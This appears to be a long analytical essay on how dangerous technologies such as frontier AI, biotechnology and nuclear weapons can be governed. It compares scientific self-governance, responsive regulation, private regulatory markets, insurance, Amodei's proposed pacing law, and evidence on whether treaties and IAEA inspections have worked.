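In 1939 Szilard almost persuaded laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark to delay publication. Frédéric Joliot in Paris worried that others would publish if he did not, and cited a rumour that an American group already had similar results. Szilard cabled that the rumour was false and that the group had joined the embargo, but Joliot published anyway. Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University then published too.

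A year later, after Germany had conquered France, the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee that he chaired. They agreed, and journals stopped publishing American fission research. One journal, *Physical Review*, handled nearly all papers in nuclear physics, so the committee didn't have to persuade each physicist. Without the American results, German scientists pursued a harder route using heavy water, which Maurer thinks largely explains why they never built a working reactor.

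The US War Department had refused to impose censorship, so the physicists were governing themselves. But they shared an enemy and expected to publish after the war, advantages that scientists who want to restrain profitable research in peacetime don't have.

Scientific communities also find it hard to overrule a minority. Maurer helped some 600 biologists who study mutations to plan a shared database. At a meeting of about 80 of them, three members said that holding the planned vote would be "unethical" and would split the community. Three hours later, the majority went home without voting. Scientists who value consensus may let any dissenter block a decision, whereas a large company can ignore a reluctant supplier.

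### Research culture as a form of government

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that strong central control and leaving science alone are not the only options. If governance means "how technologies are shaped and steered", teachers, laboratory heads, funders and professional societies already govern science. They influence which questions a student thinks worth asking and which risks a laboratory discusses before an experiment.

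Sundaram's most surprising example is do-it-yourself biology, which people practise outside universities and companies and which has a reputation for lawlessness. When she interviewed practitioners, she found many rules. National safety law applies to their laboratories, and many also require members to accept a code of ethics. Some interview applicants or make people work in pairs, so somebody else always knows what they are doing. Members help to run the laboratory and know that one scandal could damage them all, which fits Ostrom's findings well. However, a person who wanted to build a weapon could avoid the interview by working at home.

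Relying on culture can also fall short in the fields that most need it. Sundaram sees little ethical work in pathogen research beyond compliance with safety law, and says that concerns about safety and security have usually come from outsiders such as epidemiologists. Doctoral students may notice a danger, but they depend on their supervisors for money, equipment and a career. She therefore wants universities to teach students about catastrophic risk and to support those who raise concerns about it.

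### Four claimed advantages

Supporters of self-governance claim that it has four advantages over state regulation: expertise, speed, reach and willing compliance. They say that developers know more than officials and can make rules faster. Their rules can also apply across borders, since a buyer's contract binds a supplier in any country and a journal's policy applies to authors everywhere. And people who helped write a rule are more likely to think it fair and to follow it when nobody is looking.

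McGinnis (2011), in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance*, similarly credits institutions built from below with greater participation, more legitimacy among their members, and a closer fit to local circumstances. All four advantages depend on the practitioners wanting to reduce the danger. If they don't, they can use their expertise to write strict-looking rules that change nothing.

### Ostrom's principles applied to a dangerous technology

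Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asks how well Ostrom's eight principles apply to global resources and the risks of emerging technologies. Local commons have at most a few thousand users, who share a culture, want the resource to last and can learn from their mistakes. Global commons, such as the climate, can have billions of users with conflicting interests, and some of the damage is permanent. Stern concludes that six of the principles still apply at that scale but are much harder to follow. Ostrom's principle of fitting rules to local conditions possibly applies, and the principle of clear boundaries doesn't.

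Whether the members of a self-governing group can be identified depends on the technology. Frontier AI developers are relatively easy to identify because only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, but thousands of laboratories can work with dangerous microbes. Membership also changes as a technology gets cheaper, so a code that covers every developer today may cover only half of them in five years.

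**Can the rules fit the conditions?** Villagers can adjust a grazing limit after a bad summer, but Stern suggests that rules for permanent damage should account for its permanence. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a 40-year emissions budget makes more sense than a target for one future year. The equivalent for a technology that could cause an irreversible disaster would be a limit set well before the dangerous point, and people would have to give up profits based on a forecast.

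Ostrom's third principle gives users a say in writing the rules, and Stern extends it to "the range of interested and affected parties". For a technology that endangers everyone, this could mean all of humanity. Stern points to research on public participation for practical methods, but a group of companies that adopted his version would no longer be purely self-governing.

AI companies can't monitor one another as easily as herders can count their neighbours' cows, because they can't see inside rivals' data centres and want to protect their own trade secrets. Stern notes that the main users of a resource are often best placed to measure its use but have an incentive to underreport, so he wants monitors who are independent of them. That independence is harder to maintain if the monitored firms have to pay the monitors.

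The biggest difference between Hardin's herders and the people who work on a technology is how much of the harm they bear themselves. Hardin's 50 herders bear all the damage between them, so an agreement that is good for the group protects the pasture. Suppose instead that 100,000 people work on a technology, and that a project would earn them $1 billion but cause an expected $100 billion of harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people. Together they would bear $1.25 million of that harm, so they would profit by going ahead even if they had solved free riding among themselves.

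A disaster that killed everyone would kill the developers too, so they have a personal reason to be careful that an upstream polluter lacks. But they also stand to gain more than other people if the project succeeds, so they may accept a higher risk of disaster. In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, von Engelhardt and Maurer (2012) model two other ways a disaster can hurt firms, through lawsuits against suppliers and through excessive regulation imposed by governments in a backlash. Both can make strict private rules worthwhile, and both need a state with working courts or a legislature that firms fear. Political scientists describe this kind of self-governance as operating in the "shadow of hierarchy".

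A mild penalty for a first offence suits a village that shares a pasture, where one extra cow does little damage, but it is useless if a first offence could be catastrophic. Expulsion, the usual heavy penalty, may free the most reckless firm from every rule. It works only if the group controls something the firm needs, such as insurance, customers or a place to publish.

**Can they settle disputes easily?** Stern observes that the parties to a global dispute may live under different legal systems or even in different centuries. A local court, such as one farmers run for themselves, can't hear complaints from people who haven't been born yet.

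Governments have good reason to monitor industries that govern themselves, and may stop them, because the power that lets an industry enforce a safety code can also serve a cartel. Maurer gives the example of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, whose members made 60% of the country's quality women's clothing during the Depression. The guild refused to sell to shops it considered unethical, and it ran audits, trials and appeals. At least 12,000 shops cooperated, though more than half of them protested that they had no choice. The US Supreme Court eventually struck the scheme down under antitrust law.

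Small groups can govern themselves within larger ones, but Stern warns that more local freedom can do harm if it lets each group shift burdens onto others. Higher authorities may need to restrict some local choices, and should supply the knowledge that smaller groups lack.

Stern adds four principles for problems of this size: investing in science, combining expert analysis with broad public discussion, planning for institutions to change, and using several types of institution. Overall, he judges Ostrom's approach favourably because it widens the choice beyond treaties, national regulation and price incentives. On the test above, self-governance looks most promising where developers are few, depend on the same buyers or suppliers, and would suffer from each other's accidents. It looks weakest against a government programme or a lone attacker.

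### How systems with many centres go wrong

An arrangement that starts well can still decay. In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis identifies six traps that polycentric systems tend to fall into: structural inequities, a bias toward incremental change, excessive complexity, structural fissures, coordination failures, and a lack of clarity about values.

The traps can reinforce one another. A company that can afford to send staff to every standards committee will gain influence over the next set of rules, and if those rules are complicated, smaller groups will find it harder to object. The incremental bias is especially worrying for a fast-moving technology, because twenty committees may each make a sensible small adjustment while nobody has the authority to stop the whole project. McGinnis remains hopeful because people in such a system can seek a correction in several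 places, whereas people under a single authority may have only one.

Researchers know less about how this plays out over time. Baldwin, Thiel, McGinnis and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, propose a framework for tracing how the results of one period alter the rules of the next. A more basic problem, according to a critique from UC Davis, is that the theory doesn't specify how much polycentricity, or what type, would help in a given situation, so advice to use "many centres" is hard to disprove or apply. The critique also raises the question of how the theory accounts for the harm that one institution's decisions can do to another's work.

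### People who have no vote

Scientists and companies don't need the public's permission to be more careful than the law requires, but legitimacy becomes a problem when they decide which risks are worth taking with other people's lives. Sundaram notes that about 150 molecular biologists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, along with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and that the agenda left out biological warfare. Even if the attendees judged the laboratory risks perfectly, the public had no say in which risks they considered.

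In his book's chapter on legitimacy, Maurer argues mainly that companies selling to the public answer to a "shadow electorate" of consumers. Large firms often avoid competing on price, but they still compete on reputation, and shoppers can switch brands overnight. About as many Americans regularly shop at the retail chain Target as vote in midterm elections. Companies that want the public to believe them also share power with campaign groups, which can leave if the rules become a sham. Voting, like shopping, is an imprecise form of control, since a voter has to choose one candidate's whole set of policies.

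This works fairly well for tuna, where shoppers cared about dolphins and could buy another brand. It works much less well when the people a technology harms aren't its customers. People who don't pay for an AI model can't cancel a subscription in protest, and those who do pay may prefer a more capable model to a safer one. Maurer himself thinks the strongest argument against private rules is probably the power they give rich countries' companies and consumers over poorer countries. He can fairly answer that the alternative is often no rule at all, and that citizens of a dictatorship have little say in the treaties it signs.

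Outsiders could instead get seats on the private body, with the power to block its decisions. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, did roughly this by dividing its members into groups that each had to approve a measure. Its voting rules left timber producers in a permanent minority. The producers responded by founding their own standards bodies, and the worldwide programme that links them came to cover about twice as much forest as the Council did.

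## The case for combining law, markets and self-governance

Timber producers who disliked the Forest Stewardship Council's rules founded their own certification schemes, but they could not have replaced a law that way. People who favour a combined system want the state's power to compel and practitioners' knowledge, as well as insurers, auditors and courts, which can make carelessness expensive.

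### Persuasion first, with penalties behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, gave the best-known account of how law and self-governance can fit together. They were puzzled that American regulation was often ineffective despite being more adversarial in tone than other countries' regulation. They proposed an **enforcement pyramid**, with a wide base where the regulator tries to persuade a company to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence.

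Most cases should end at the base, where regulators use persuasion, because the company knows they can escalate. Braithwaite writes in *responsive regulation* that signalling the capacity to escalate "motivates cooperative problem solving at the base of the pyramid". An inspector who settles a problem by persuasion in a day can also visit many more companies than one who spends a year in court.

To guard against regulatory capture, Braithwaite wants a third party, such as a union or campaign group, to take part. Poor countries often can't escalate against a powerful corporation on their own, so he suggests their regulators enlist other organisations to add pressure. Small countries facing the largest AI companies have much the same problem.

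Like Ostrom's graduated penalties, the pyramid suits small first offences better than catastrophic ones. But Braithwaite treats starting gently as only a presumption, and a regulator can escalate before any harm occurs, in response to warning signs such as a skipped test or an unreported near miss. For the worst dangers, the regulator can require a licence before the work begins.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through, even though they most needed to improve. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation "cannot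 replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

They found that facilities kept their promises more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions, which complicates the idea that threats make voluntary codes work. Regularly inspecting everyone seems to help a voluntary code more than coercing a company into signing it. If that carries over to AI, a pledge that companies sign to head off a bill is unlikely to work.

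Regulators don't choose whom to watch at random, so the closely watched facilities may have differed in other ways. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries*. They compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that it had not picked. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. This is good evidence that inspections reduce frequent, visible harms, but much weaker evidence that they would prevent a disaster that has never happened.

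### What it takes to make cheating unprofitable

Suppose a firm can gain $5 million by cutting corners on safety and has a 20% chance of getting caught. Expulsion from its trade association would cost it $10 million. The expected loss is 20% of that, or $2 million, so the firm cheats. If a regulator can order a shutdown that costs $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million and the firm complies. At this rate of detection, the penalty has to exceed $25 million to deter the firm.

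| Penalty | Cost to the firm | Chance of getting caught | Chance that the penalty follows | Expected loss | Does the firm cheat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | $10 million | 20% | 100% | $2 million | Yes |
| Shutdown | $100 million | 20% | 100% | $20 million | No |
| Shutdown, but the regulator often backs down | $100 million | 20% | 20% | $4 million | Yes |
| Fine that the regulator always collects | $30 million | 20% | 100% | $6 million | No |
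| Expulsion, with well-informed monitors | $10 million | 60% | 100% | $6 million | No |

Governments hesitate to close a large employer or a supplier to the army. A huge penalty does not deter companies that know the regulator is afraid to use it. A smaller fine imposed for every violation can deter them better, which is a reason for the middle levels of the pyramid.

Better detection can also replace a harsher penalty. People in an industry are often good at noticing a colleague's shortcuts, and the state is good at punishing them, so the two can divide the work. In the United States, for example, the nuclear operators' institute reviews plants that a federal regulator can close.

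The penalty needed to deter a violation grows with the gain from it. If cutting corners would gain an AI company $5 billion and the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty must exceed $25 billion, which is more than many companies are worth. A regulator then has to catch far more violations or stop the dangerous step beforehand.

### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a different division of labour. The government would require AI companies to buy regulation from private regulators, which could be businesses or nonprofits. These regulators would write the detailed requirements, and the government could authorise them to collect fines. The government would supervise the market and judge whether the regulators were achieving the results it had set.

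For self-driving cars, a government might allow at most one serious crash per 100 million miles. One private regulator might require thousands of hours of simulated driving, and another might install monitoring software in every car. If the cars overseen by one regulator crashed twice as often as the limit allows, that regulator would lose its licence. Officials would have to count crashes, but they would not need to know how to test the software.

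In Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), a private regulator needs a licence in each jurisdiction where it operates. A regulator with licences in thirty countries could apply the same technical rules in all of them without a treaty, and each government could still withdraw its own licence. But the rules would not cover a country that refused to take part.

The scheme works best if the government can measure the outcome it wants. It can count car crashes, but if no AI system has ever permanently escaped human control, it can't compare regulators by the number of escapes under each. It would have to measure something else, such as the share of staged escape attempts that a company's safeguards stop. A company might pass such a test and still fail in a real emergency. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems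 are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Insurance and the harms it cannot cover

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes ways to reduce AI risk by measuring and pricing it, from complete self-governance to government mandates with punishments. Compulsory insurance is one way to price risk by law. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. An insurer would charge at least $5 million a year. If better security halved the risk, that minimum would fall to $2.5 million, so the company would have a reason to buy the security if it cost less than the saving. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company.

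American nuclear power shows both the value of insurance and its limits. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant carries private insurance, and after a large accident every reactor operator in the country has to contribute to a common fund. Each operator can therefore lose money through another's carelessness, so it has a reason to care about the worst-run plant. But the insurance and the fund together provide only about $16 billion, far less than the cost of the Fukushima disaster, which Japan's government puts at more than 20 trillion yen (well over $100 billion).

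Some harms are uninsurable because they exceed insurers' capital, and others because there have been too few past losses to calculate a premium. Insurers also have no financial reason to guard against extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If a project has a 10% chance of a minor accident and a 0.1% chance of an uninsurable $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion. To make the company take that into account, a court would have to charge it an extra $10 billion after the minor accident. Few companies could pay that, and few insurers would cover it. The remedy also does nothing if the disaster comes without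 a smaller accident first.

### Amodei's plan as a combined system

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a five-element law on frontier AI that uses several of these tools.

| Element | What the law would require | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | The company, which shares sensitive details with evaluators or regulators |
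| Testing and auditing | Tests for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Government agencies or outside bodies they license, with government power to block a release or an internal training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to safety practices roughly like an employee's | Outsiders who work inside the company |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model can help to improve its successors | The company, under a legal duty |
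| Pacing | A halt to models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security | A qualified agency |

The licensed testers resemble Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, and the power to stop a training run belongs near the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, compares the embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. He also notes that Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer. Such thresholds avoid some of the problems with fixed computing limits, but they require someone to measure capability and safety well enough to compare them.

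Courts would keep their role too. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law, but rejects the view that liability alone is enough. He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that American states could pass stricter rules in most areas.

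Amodei relies on the market for talent as well. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may exaggerate their reasons to fit in at Anthropic. He also points out that a company that leads on safety by leading the field pushes its rivals to develop capabilities faster.

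Anthropic has begun to apply parts of the plan to itself. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

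Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a critical level once it starts to improve itself. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Free riding helps explain the gap, since Anthropic's competitors don't have to wait.

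On the same day, two leaders of OpenAI published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes. Parekh observes that it includes no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. It therefore relies on persuasion and uses none of the pyramid's higher levels.

The plan may not become law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but one political scientist quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

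### How a combination can fail

A voluntary scheme can delay a law if it leads legislators to believe that the problem is under control. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% a year, a voluntary code would lower it by 15%, and a law would halve it. If there is no code and the law arrives after two years, the total risk over ten years is about 6%. If the code starts at once but delays the law by two more years, the total is 6.4%. In this example, the code raises the total risk if it delays the law by more than about ten months.

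In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a related worry about whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

But a voluntary code can prepare the way for a law. Several AI companies had published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 made them compulsory for large developers in 2025. A company that already pays for precautions has a reason to want its rivals to pay for them too. Legislators can reduce the danger of delay by setting a date on which a law replaces the code. If no law was coming anyway, even a weak code is an improvement.

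A serious objection to regulatory markets is that private regulators may compete by being lenient, since companies can choose their regulator and switch to another. Clark and Hadfield reply that these regulators would not compete on how far they achieve public goals, because the government sets those goals and oversees the results. Their reply is convincing for car crashes but less so for dangers that are hard to measure.

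An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests another remedy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to hire private pollution auditors. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported illegal emissions as legal. For some plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then reduced their pollution. An AI law could assign evaluators the same way. This would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but evaluators could still compete for a place on the approved list.

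Overlapping bodies can also leave nobody clearly responsible. If three independent checkers each catch 60% of dangerous faults, only 6.4% get past all of them. If each relaxes because the others are there and catches only 25%, 42% get through, slightly more than the 40% that one careful checker would miss. Overlap also costs money. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) warns that a regulatory patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants one federal law that overrides the states' rules. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a Senate draft from September would do this, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

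A single rulebook is easier to follow than separate state rules, but if it is too weak, no state can correct it. Legislators could get much of the benefit of both by standardising the paperwork and letting states set stricter limits. To keep responsibility clear, the law can name one official who must approve each dangerous step and answer for the decision. Other bodies could then raise an alarm or order a stop, but their silence would not count as approval.

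### Which level should do what

A sensible rule is to give each task to the lowest level of governance that can detect violations, impose penalties that outweigh the gains, and be held accountable by most of the people at risk. If a lower level meets only some of these conditions, a higher level should supply what is missing and leave the rest of the work where it is. Applying this rule requires knowing several facts about the technology.

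| What people need to know | How it affects the division of work |
|---|---|
| How much a firm gains by cheating, and how often it gets caught | If an association's expected penalty is smaller than the gain, the state has to add a larger one |
| Whether small accidents come before large ones | If they do, codes can improve and insurers can set premiums; if not, somebody needs the power to refuse permission in advance |
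| Whether anyone can measure safety | If so, licensed private bodies can compete to provide it; if not, the government needs its own experts and closer supervision |
| Where the victims live, and whether developers can move | If most victims live abroad or developers can easily leave, national rules need international support |
| How many people or countries could cause the disaster alone, and whether they share a choke point | If they are few or depend on the same supplier, a small agreement may be enough; otherwise almost every country has to take part |
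| Whether governments develop it in secret | If so, neither company codes nor national regulators can be relied on, and states need some way to check one another |

For example, the companies that sell custom DNA know how to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but their association cannot make non-members do it. Under this rule, governments would require every supplier to screen but leave much of the method to the specialists. Because a customer could order from another country, governments would also need to agree on a minimum standard. If laboratories began to make long stretches of DNA on their own machines, suppliers would no longer see the orders, and the duty to screen would have to move to the companies that make the machines.

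## Whether treaties and international agencies have controlled dangerous technologies

If customers can order dangerous DNA from abroad, governments have to agree on a common standard, so it matters whether such agreements work. More than 250,000 international treaties exist, but for a long time nobody had brought together the research on their effects. Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, spent ten years doing this with colleagues, and they called the result *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). One of those colleagues, Mathieu Poirier, answers "Not really" to the title question of Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

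### What 224 studies of treaties found

Hoffman describes how a team searched for studies of treaties' effects in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. The team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. They then statistically pooled the results of the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis.

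Those studies measured things as different as child labour and trade flows. Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, to compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a treaty seems to cut child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2 points, Z is 2, and chance alone would produce a result that far from zero only about 5% of the time. But Z mixes the size of an effect with the amount of data behind it. Four times as much data would halve the standard error and double Z, even if the estimated effect stayed the same.

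Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The treaty with the most harmful results was the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, after which child labour rose. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences when they ignore them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with a fall in child labour, although it does not address children.

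For the five unsuccessful fields, the team also compared treaties with different designs. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. Enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was the only feature that seemed to help. The team had planned the comparison by enforcement in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it did not find the pattern by trying many comparisons. But governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case that intention, rather than the penalties, would explain the better results.

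Two further results complicate the case for a worldwide treaty. Treaties' effects tended to be smaller when more countries took part in the negotiations, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everyone can accept it. The effects were also largest around signing, much smaller at ratification, and absent when the treaty came into legal force. Poirier and Hoffman think this suggests that treaties work more through social pressure than through law. It could also mean that governments sign after they have already started to change their behavior.

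This carries over to weapons less than the paper's title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties have either failed or had too little rigorous study, which are very different things. Statistical methods need many events, and governments rarely start to build a nuclear bomb, whereas child labour changes every year in every country.

Comparing members with non-members can also be misleading when a treaty influences both. If a treaty leads members to cut a pollutant by 90%, and its trade rules push non-members to cut it by 80%, the comparison would show an effect of only 10 percentage points. "Oversight" is also a broad category that includes both committees that read governments' reports on human rights and inspectors who weigh plutonium. Learning how well treaties control dangerous technologies requires looking at individual treaties.

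### The 1946 plan and what replaced it

The first and most ambitious plan came in March 1946, when a group of advisers to the US government, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own or control every uranium mine and every plant able to make bomb material. They had concluded that inspection alone would fail, because the same plants can supply both power stations and bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. If the authority alone could run such plants, any plant run by someone else would be proof of a violation. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its soil would not get far ahead of the others.

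Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

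The delegates who heard Baruch speak knew how large the harm could be, because American bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki ten months earlier. In the efficacy formula, his plan had a very high r (the share of the risk it would remove) but a q (its chance of being adopted) close to zero. Historians still disagree about whether Baruch's demands made the plan fail or whether Stalin, whose bomb programme was well under way, would have refused any plan.

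Governments later settled for keeping account of nuclear material. They founded the IAEA in 1957, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors then check these declarations. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg and ships out 790 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 105 kg, somebody may have taken 5 kg, or the scales may be slightly off, since a 1% error on 800 kg is 8 kg. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the explosive isotope in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. Because a measurement error could hide that much plutonium, inspectors also use seals, cameras and swabs that pick up microscopic traces of uranium.

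### Iraq hid its programme and North Korea walked out

This system failed badly in Iraq. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that coalition forces discovered in 1991 that Iraq had a complete weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and that experts later judged it might have been less than a year from a test. Inspectors had been visiting Iraq's declared facilities all along, but they had checked only that the material Iraq listed was where it should be, not whether its declarations were complete.

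The agency's board then decided that inspectors should look for undeclared material as well, and in 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol that widens their access. More than 130 countries have accepted it. The agency can still miss hidden sites, and it largely missed a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

The inspectors did their job in North Korea. In 1992 the government told them that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but their samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let them see two suspected waste sites. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its known reactor for eight years. When the deal broke down, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better instruments would have made no difference, because the governments that knew about the violation could not agree on any measure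 that would stop it.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is still in the treaty, but the inspections have largely collapsed. Under a 2015 agreement Iran kept its uranium at low enrichment, and the IAEA confirmed this. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the deal's limits. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, after more than six years of unresolved questions about uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The attacks lasted 12 days, and the United States joined them.

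EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) gives the agency's last estimate, dating from 13 June, of Iran's most sensitive stock: 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for more than ten bombs by the agency's measure, although Iran would probably enrich it further before using it in a weapon.

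The agency's rules required the board to report the breach to the UN Security Council. The board held off at its meetings in June, September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026 to give Iran more time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The board voted to report Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The referral could lead to sanctions but probably won't, because Russia and China, which both voted against it, have vetoes (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*).

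Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the attacks caused the supposed breach, and Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) adds that Iran suspended cooperation in late June 2025 partly because the agency had not condemned them. The timing doesn't fully support the spokesman's claim, since the board made its finding the day before the attacks began. But Iran has a real safety problem, because a new war broke out on 28 February 2026 and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further hits on nuclear facilities. The Western governments answer, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the agency sees no current technical or safety reason to stay away.

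By November 2026 little had improved. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material. Iranian lawmakers have submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to the state broadcaster PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The treaty's latest review conference ended in deadlock, the third in a row to fail (Arete News' *Iran nuclear dispute returns to Security Council on verification gap* (2026)).

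Governments could draw the bad lesson that it is safer to leave the treaty and build weapons, because Iran stayed in and was bombed, while North Korea left, built weapons and was not bombed. The episode also shows the value of inspections. Until June 2025 the agency could say how much uranium Iran had, but in the year and a half since then nobody has been able to verify how much there is or where it went.

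### How much credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves

In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then and nine have them now, though dozens could afford to build one. China tested its first bomb in 1964, before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only member to have left. According to CSIS, no country has managed to build a bomb while the treaty and its inspections applied to it.

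Sceptics think the treaty mainly separates countries that already wanted a bomb from those that didn't. Suppose 90 countries have no interest in a bomb and all join, while 10 want one and stay out. If five of the 10 start a weapons programme, the share of countries with a programme is 50% outside the treaty and zero inside, even though the treaty hasn't changed any country's behaviour.

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that countries choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They estimated how likely each country was to join in a given year, then compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% per year for non-members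 and 1.14% for members, which is 83% lower. Fuhrmann and Lupu also reviewed 13 quantitative studies, of which six had linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no link.

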